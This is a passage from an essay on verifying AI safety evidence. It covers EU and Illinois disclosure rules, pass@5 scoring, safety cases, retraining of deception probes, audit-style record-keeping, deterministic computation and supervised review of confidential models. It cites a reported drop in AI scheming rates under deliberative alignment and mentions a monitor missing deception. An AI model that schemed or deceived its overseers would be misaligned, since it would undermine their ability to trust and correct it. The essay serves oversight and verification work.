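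The public will learn much less. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days. It must also publish machine-readable summaries of its own risk assessments. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* links these summaries to the verification of claims about models. Machine-readable tables make it easy to compare companies' figures, but they don't contain enough information to retrain a probe.

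### What developers publish

Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the whole Model Report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The developer publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes results at a high level and may leave out sensitive commercial information. If it gives a single miss rate for a probe, readers may therefore be unable to tell whether the figure comes from one training run or fifty.

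Outside reviewers can compare what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checked reports from eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, against the Code's requirements on elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. Newer models have since replaced the ones in those reports. How well a company elicits a model's capabilities is a separate question from whether a result would recur.

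A reader could easily confuse the two in one entry of the comparison, which records "pass@5" results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under this measure, a model solves a task if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the pass@5 score is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. The measure suits a search for dangerous abilities because an attacker can also try several times.

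But five attempts are not five repetitions of the evaluation. They vary the model's random choice of words, and the score combines their results, so readers cannot see how much the results differed. If a judge grades the attempts, the same judge grades all five, and its mistakes can accumulate. If it wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts, independently each time, a model that never succeeds will get a pass@5 score of almost 10%.

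Another published result could be cited for two different claims. According to Feakins and colleagues, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that a training method called deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If the developer has tested the released model, the lower rate can support a claim about that model, subject to grading errors. A safety case for the next model might cite the same result as proof that the method itself works, but supporting that claim would require repeating the training.

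Some objections are less serious because the effect is large. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest answers but missed no scheming, a measured fall from 10% to 0.9% would be a true fall from about 9.5% to 0.4%. The method would still look effective, but more than half of the remaining flags would be false alarms. Developers who report a large improvement can therefore use a less precise judge than developers who, like the one in entry 4, report a rate just below a limit.

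### Evidence quality in the safety case literature

In the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, the developer explains in detail how it produced each piece of evidence, what the results were and how someone verified them, and states how confident it is in each claim. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convincingly argues that it is safe. For entry 1, the developer would therefore have to show that testing one probe is enough, and the reviewer wouldn't have to prove that a second probe would fail.

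In its 2024 plans, AISI expected safety cases to combine experiments with conceptual and mathematical arguments, failed attempts by motivated experts to break the safety measures, and evidence about the company and the setting. It also sketched how a developer could use methods for examining a model's internal workings, either only to detect misalignment, with expert attacks or other evidence to support their accuracy, or to remove it as well. In the detection case, repeating a probe's training would be one kind of "other evidence", though it would show consistency more than accuracy.

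AISI presented its sketches as a way to map open problems, not as a finished standard, and considered full safety cases for much more advanced models impossible at the time. Buhl and colleagues also call the methodology early-stage.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, are more critical. They object that AI developers try to show a system is safe by testing it at the end and finding nothing wrong. Aircraft makers test their engines too, but their safety argument also relies on decisions made throughout design and production. A file that reported only the final probe's miss rate would have the weakness they describe. Records of how the developer chose the training data, how many probes it trained and why it kept the final one would add evidence about the process.

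They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic document that confirms a decision already made. They see a similar concern behind criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a well-made safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk. Their main text does not discuss retraining, but retraining can also lead to paper safety. A developer could fit ten probes to identical data, report ten matching numbers, and learn almost nothing about whether the probes detect deception.

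### Should regulators fix a number of retrainings?

The main argument for a fixed rule is that outsiders could check it. The EU Code requires "consistent" results without defining consistency. It bases best practice on what providers of the most advanced models accept, so reporting single runs could become the standard if those providers routinely do it. Signatories' evaluations must be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, but a developer and a regulator could argue at length about whether that includes retraining. A rule such as "train ten probes and report all ten" would make the requirement clear, and an auditor in Illinois could verify compliance in an afternoon.

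Simple rules also help regulators that are short of experts, because a small team can count runs more easily than it can judge a long argument about why one run is enough. In 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that its staff were already under constant deadline pressure.

A fixed rule can still give a false sense of precision. Suppose the rule requires at least nine of ten retrained probes to meet the 5% limit. A recipe whose probes miss the limit 20% of the time would pass this test 38% of the time, while one whose probes miss it only 5% of the time would be rejected 9% of the time. If the developer of the worse recipe ran the test three times and reported only the best attempt, the chance of passing would rise to 76%. The rule would therefore have to cover unreported attempts as well as the number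 of runs.

Opponents can also point to the history of safety cases. Older industries relied on detailed design rules until accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led critics to argue that such rules did not make companies examine the safety of their systems thoroughly. Buhl and colleagues explain that safety cases emerged as the alternative. In a safety case, a developer argues that it has achieved an outcome, rather than that it has followed a procedure. Feakins and colleagues reject a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, arguing that this would remove the flexibility that justifies the format.

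Early rules could lock in choices that researchers are still revising. For example, a regulator might require that 80% of a dictionary's features recur with a cosine of at least 0.7. Developers could meet that target by using smaller dictionaries or a type that reconstructs activations less well, and might lose the rare feature that a safety reviewer most needs. A single threshold would also suit the four artefacts badly, because the cost and value of retraining differ so much between a linear probe and a large reward model. The Code's chairs suggested a review about every two years, with emergency changes only in exceptional cases, so a poor threshold could last through several generations of models.

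Strict rules might also discourage developers from looking inside their models. If a company had to train twenty dictionaries before citing one feature, it might leave the feature out and report only behavioural tests. The Code limits this to some extent, because signatories must report all relevant evaluation results, including those from a dictionary they have already used. But a company can avoid the extra work by never training a dictionary. Any estimate of how many would do so is a guess. Omitting weak evidence may also do less harm than persuading a regulator with it.

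Safety engineers can set requirements without holding every company to the same number. British regulators expect companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that a company may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If this principle were applied to retraining, developers would struggle to justify refitting a linear probe only once, because another fit takes so little compute, while the developer of a large reward model could argue for stopping after a few runs.

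Feakins and colleagues also see promise in safety integrity levels, under which engineers assess a risk and then decide how reliable a component must be. They acknowledge long-standing doubts about these levels but think equivalent standards for frontier AI could make the process clearer. A regulator could apply the same idea to learned artefacts by requiring more retraining when a safety case depends heavily on one probe, much as bank regulators expect closer review of models that matter more.

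The objections to requiring a fixed number of runs are much weaker against a duty to disclose how many times a developer trained an artefact and what happened each time. Disclosure would not favour any type of dictionary or require extra training, and it would let a regulator learn what developers already do before deciding how much to demand. Developers might train fewer probes to avoid reporting bad ones, but a reviewer would at least know when a result came from a single run.

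## What must the file contain for an outsider to repeat the result?

An outsider can repeat a result only with access to the artefact, its test inputs, its training recipe and a list of every training run, including those the developer discarded. The detailed record-keeping rules for financial audits call for a file that another auditor can understand. That standard would not be enough here, because a reviewer can understand how a developer trained a probe without being able to train it again.

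### What financial auditors keep

Suppose a company's clerk compares every invoice with a delivery note before paying it. An auditor could ask the clerk about this or watch the clerk work, but repeating the comparison on a sample of paid invoices is a stronger test. Auditors call this reperformance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States, defines it in *AS 1105* as the "independent execution of procedures or controls" that company staff originally performed. Recalculation, which only checks the arithmetic, is a separate procedure. The board does not accept staff's answers alone as sufficient evidence.

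Auditors decide when to use reperformance. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023) lists it among the procedures they can combine, along with inspection and observation.

PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires an auditor's own records to enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, results and conclusions. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2023) has almost the same requirement. Entry 1 of the invented file could meet it with a page explaining that the developer trained a linear probe on honest and deceptive answers and that the probe missed 80 of 2,000. Nobody could rebuild the probe from that page, because it omits the prompts that produced the answers. Natarajan and colleagues found that the prompts affected their deception probes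 more than any other choice they tested.

Other parts of the audit standards are more useful for learned artefacts. An auditor who inspects every 40th invoice, starting with number 452, can record that rule and the source of the invoices instead of listing each invoice inspected. A seed can likewise describe a random split of training data if the file also includes the code that turns the seed into a split. The PCAOB also warns auditors not to project results from hand-picked items to items they did not inspect, and the same caution applies to results from hand-picked seeds.

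Auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter, but IAASA lets them leave out superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. A developer might argue that 99 rejected probes are drafts. If the developer claims that the recipe works, a rejected probe with a 7% miss rate contradicts the claim and belongs in the file. The rejected probes don't contradict a claim that covers only the chosen probe, but reviewers still need to know how many were rejected and which answers the developer used to choose among the probes.

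The IAASB is revising the international auditing standards, but the new versions are unlikely to mention seeds or retraining. In August, it proposed a new definition of audit evidence and chose general principles over rules for particular technologies (IAASB, 2026). Comments close on 15 December, and the board's target for the final text is the fourth quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

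### A record for each artefact

No standard prescribes the following list, which adapts the auditors' rules to the deception probe in entry 1.

| Record | Contents for the deception probe | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelled conversations, the prompts behind them, the training and test split, and a hash of each file | Reviewers can't check whether test answers also appeared in training |
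| Code and settings | Training script, library versions, layer, tokens read, penalty on large weights | A rebuilt probe may differ for unknown reasons |
| Seeds | The seed for the split and the seed for the starting weights | Reviewers can't separate an error from a different random draw |
| Hardware and numerical format | GPU model and number, batch size, precision | A changed verdict could come from rounding |
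| Weights | The probe's *w* and *b*, and hashes of the probe and the language model it reads | Reviewers may test the wrong version |
| Decision rule | The threshold and how the developer set it | Moving the threshold could produce almost any miss rate |
| Raw outputs | All 2,000 answers, labels and probe scores | Reviewers have to take the total on trust |
| All runs | Every probe trained, including crashes and rejects | A lucky run looks typical |
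| Selection rule | For example, lowest validation loss, with the date of the decision | Reviewers can't estimate the bias from choosing |

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one character in the file gives a different hash, so a reviewer can confirm that two files are identical by comparing their hashes instead of reading them. But a hash does not show that the file's contents are correct, and nobody can rebuild a lost file from it.

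The dictionary feature's entry should also include the passages that led to its label and the method used to write the label. The reward model's entry also needs the instructions given to raters and both scores for every test pair. The judge's entry should add the full prompt, the exact model version, the sampling settings, the date of each call and the complete replies.

Only some of this material is difficult to store. If the probe reads 4,096 numbers per answer, in a 16-bit format, the activations for all 2,000 test answers take up about 16 megabytes. For a dictionary trained on a billion tokens, activations of the same size per token would take up about 8 terabytes. In that case, the developer could instead store the text, the hash of the language model and the code that regenerates the activations.

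### Records from published research

Plascencia's study of dictionaries trained on artificial activations provides a nearly complete record. All its random choices derive from one published master seed, 20260805. The program draws the starting weights on a CPU in high precision before converting them, so the same seed gives the same starting weights on any GPU. Because the training data are artificial, an outsider can regenerate them and compare their hashes with the published ones. Plascencia also preregistered the definitions of success, named the GPU and library version, and checked the training calculations against an independent implementation.

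Even so, the paper contains two inconsistent statements about which trained dictionaries are public. According to one, the repository holds the initial and final weights of all 200. The other lists final weights for only six of the ten settings, which would leave 80 dictionaries without final weights. An outsider would have to retrain those before testing them, which would take about 41 hours at the reported 10.2 hours per setting.

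Afrin and Shihab provide a table of the minimum information to report for reward models and judges. It covers the model that generates the answers, its sampling settings, the judges, the preference training, the rule for selecting training data, the evaluation and the statistics. For judges, the entries include hashes of the model files, the data used to calibrate the scores and the formula that puts them on a common scale. They add that a checklist does not replace the actual values. A safety file also needs the hardware, numerical format and discarded runs, which the table omits.

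Some of their own experiments did not meet this minimum. They loaded public models by repository name without recording the exact revision hash, and they say they cannot honestly reconstruct the missing hashes. The summary of an early experiment also lacked results for individual prompts, so when they later found that one comparison had used unsuitable thresholds, they could not recompute it and left it out.

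A detailed log of raw outputs can make up for some omissions. Khatri did not record the words the language models generated, but did store the models' output scores at four positions. The models always picked the highest-scoring word, so Khatri could recover the words at those positions without running the models again. If two runs first diverged between those positions, Khatri could not tell exactly where.

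### Three grades of check

The least demanding check is to recalculate the result from stored outputs. For entry 1, the reviewer needs the 2,000 scores, the labels and the threshold, but no access to the language model. This check can reveal a counting error, duplicated answers or a wrong confidence interval. A reviewer who also has the text of the answers can find wrong labels. But the reviewer has to trust that the scores came from the probe in the file.

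Rerunning the artefact leaves the reviewer with less to take on trust. With the saved activations and the probe's weights, a reviewer can recompute every score on a laptop. To confirm that the activations are genuine, the reviewer also has to run the language model on the saved answers, which requires the model's weights or a developer who will run it under supervision. This grade is reperformance of the test and establishes repeatability. It can expose a mislabelled version, an altered score or a result that depends on the serving set-up.

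Retraining requires the most access, because the reviewer needs the training data, the labels, the code, the base model and enough computing power. If the reviewer retrains a linear probe with the recorded seed and gets very different weights, the file probably omits a step or a setting. Retraining with new seeds can show whether the filed result depended on a lucky seed, but not whether the probe detects the right property.

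A reviewer can apply all three grades (recalculation, rerunning and retraining) to a probe in a day or so. A large reward model is easy to rerun on 2,000 pairs, but retraining it may cost too much to do more than a few times. Once a provider has retired a hosted judge, only recalculation is possible. IAASA recognises a similar problem with electronic records that a company may delete. Auditors can ask the company to keep the records, or do their work while the records still exist. A reviewer should therefore rerun a hosted judge before the provider retires it.

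### The price of bit-for-bit identity

Requiring an exact match makes a check easy to interpret, because any difference must come from an error, a missing detail or tampering. It also slows the computation, because graphics processors must add numbers in a fixed order.

In training, part of the problem comes from attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different words. Many processing units add their results to the same total as they finish, so the order can vary between runs. Deterministic kernels (small programs that each run one operation on a graphics processor) fix the order, which makes some units wait. *DASH* (2026) reports that this can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, and presents schedules that make the deterministic version of this step up to 1.28 times faster.

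*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run in which every calculation was reproducible to the bit and the software hashed the training state during the run. The run used about 5% of the hardware's theoretical capacity, roughly a tenth of what optimised kernels achieve without guaranteeing bitwise reproducibility. Hashing added about six seconds per step because the software first had to copy the state off the graphics processors. Hashing on those processors instead should remove most of that delay.

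Deterministic kernels are not enough when a model is serving users. As Khatri points out, they give identical results only while the batch keeps the same shape, and a busy server changes its batches constantly. Batch-invariant kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that they gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. The slowdown was about 61.5% at first, and later engineering reduced it to about 34%. *CoRun* (2026) reports throughput losses of up to 74% and proposes scheduling and padding requests instead. With the method in *LLM-42* (2026), the server generates text in the usual fast way, rechecks it with a fixed order of arithmetic and rolls back when the results differ.

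Even with batch-invariant kernels, a reviewer with different equipment may not be able to repeat the result. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that splitting a model across a different number of graphics processors also changes its outputs, and provides kernels that keep the arithmetic consistent across these splits.

A developer can limit the slowdown by using these kernels only for the runs in the file. Generating 10,000 test answers at a quarter of the normal speed is practical, even if serving every user that way is not. But the test set-up would then differ from the one users get, so the developer should also repeat the test once in the ordinary set-up and report any difference.

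For most claims, a tolerance stated in advance is a reasonable substitute for bit-identical results. The developer could specify that rerunning the probe on the saved answers should change no more than 10 of its 2,000 verdicts. At the rate Khatri measured for identical prompts, one or two would change. However, a small error or alteration could go undetected within the tolerance.

An exact repeat can be mistaken for evidence that a result holds across seeds. Khatri retrained all the probes from the same stored activations with the same seed and got exactly the same 7,776 accuracy figures, but notes that this does not measure how much a probe would change under a different seed. A developer who runs a recipe 59 times with one seed has only one independent result. If that result is a pass, the 95% confidence upper bound on the recipe's failure rate is 95%, whereas 59 independent passes would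 lower it to 5%.

### Checking confidential models and data

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of the record. A frontier model's weights are valuable and dangerous to leak, and training conversations may contain users' private information. Even when developers withhold this material, reviewers can do more than read a summary.

One option is for the reviewer to run the checks on an isolated computer at the developer's premises and leave with only the results. The developer should hand over hashes of the model and the probe before it learns which answers the reviewer will pick, and the reviewer should compute the hashes again on that computer to confirm that they match. Otherwise the developer could swap in a better probe just for the review.

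If machine time is short, the reviewer can rerun a random sample, as long as the reviewer chooses it. Suppose the developer had recorded 20 misses as catches, just enough to hide a true miss rate of 5%. A random sample of 300 of the 2,000 answers would include at least one of the altered records 96% of the time.

A trusted third party, such as a government institute or a specialist laboratory, can do the work when the auditor lacks the skills or the clearance. The PCAOB regards evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than indirect evidence. An auditor who relies on a specialist hired by the company has to assess the specialist's ability and whether the company can influence the findings. The auditor also has to consider any restrictions on what a third party provides. For example, if a laboratory's contract forbids it to disclose how many probes the developer rejected, its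 report can't support a claim about the recipe.

Cryptographic evidence could reduce the need for trust. In a simple scheme, the developer saves the state of training at regular intervals and gives the reviewer a hash of each state and of the data used in between. The reviewer then picks some intervals at random, reruns them under supervision and checks that each ends in the recorded state. *OPEN-1B* shows that a team can produce such hashes for a model of a billion parameters, with the slowdown described above.

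A reviewer who checks only some of the intervals can miss a forgery. If the developer replaced the weights during one of 1,000 intervals, a reviewer who reran 50 would have a 5% chance of finding out. Without bit-for-bit identity, the reviewer also has to accept small differences, and a forger could hide changes within them. More importantly for learned artefacts, a perfect proof of one training run doesn't show whether the developer did 99 others. The developer would have to register every run before it started, and the reviewer would need a way to detect unregistered runs, such as records of computer use. A proof also can't show that people labelled the data correctly.

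Hashes can leak information too. If a developer publishes the hash of a confidential threshold with two decimal places, anyone can hash all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the value before hashing prevents this.

Fully retraining a probe or a small dictionary under supervision is simpler than any cryptographic proof. Cryptographic evidence would be most useful for large reward models and the underlying language model, which a reviewer can't afford to retrain.

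### When to check again

Auditors may reuse evidence from an earlier audit, but IAASA expects them to establish that it is still relevant. For learned artefacts, the work this requires depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new base model, or further training of the old one | Retrain probes and dictionaries on the new activations and test them again |
| New training data, labels or instructions to raters | Retrain, then compare the old and new artefacts on the same test items |
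| A new numerical format, batch size, number of GPUs or version of the serving software | Rerun the artefact on saved inputs, then on newly generated text |
| A new judge version or prompt | Grade the saved answers again and compare the verdicts with human labels |
| A new threshold | Recalculate misses and false alarms from the stored scores |
| New kinds of users, languages or attacks | Test the existing artefact on a fresh sample, and retrain it only if it fails |
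| Contradictory evidence, such as deception that the monitor missed | Find the cause before relying on the claim again |

Developers can easily overlook a change to the software environment because the artefact itself stays the same, but after one such change the published Mistral-7B probe stopped far fewer attacks. Hosted judges still need regular checks on saved answers. An annual audit, such as the one Illinois will require, could come many months after a change, so the developer has to watch for most of these events itself.

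Each new check should go into the file beside the old one. Under PCAOB rules, auditors may add to a completed file but not delete from it, and every addition needs a date, a name and a reason. Keeping the original result also lets the developer detect slow deterioration. Suppose a probe initially misses 80 answers, and each of ten software updates makes it miss three more. Each change looks harmless compared with the previous version, but together they raise the total to 110 and the miss rate from 4% to 5.5%. The developer should therefore compare each rerun with the original result.
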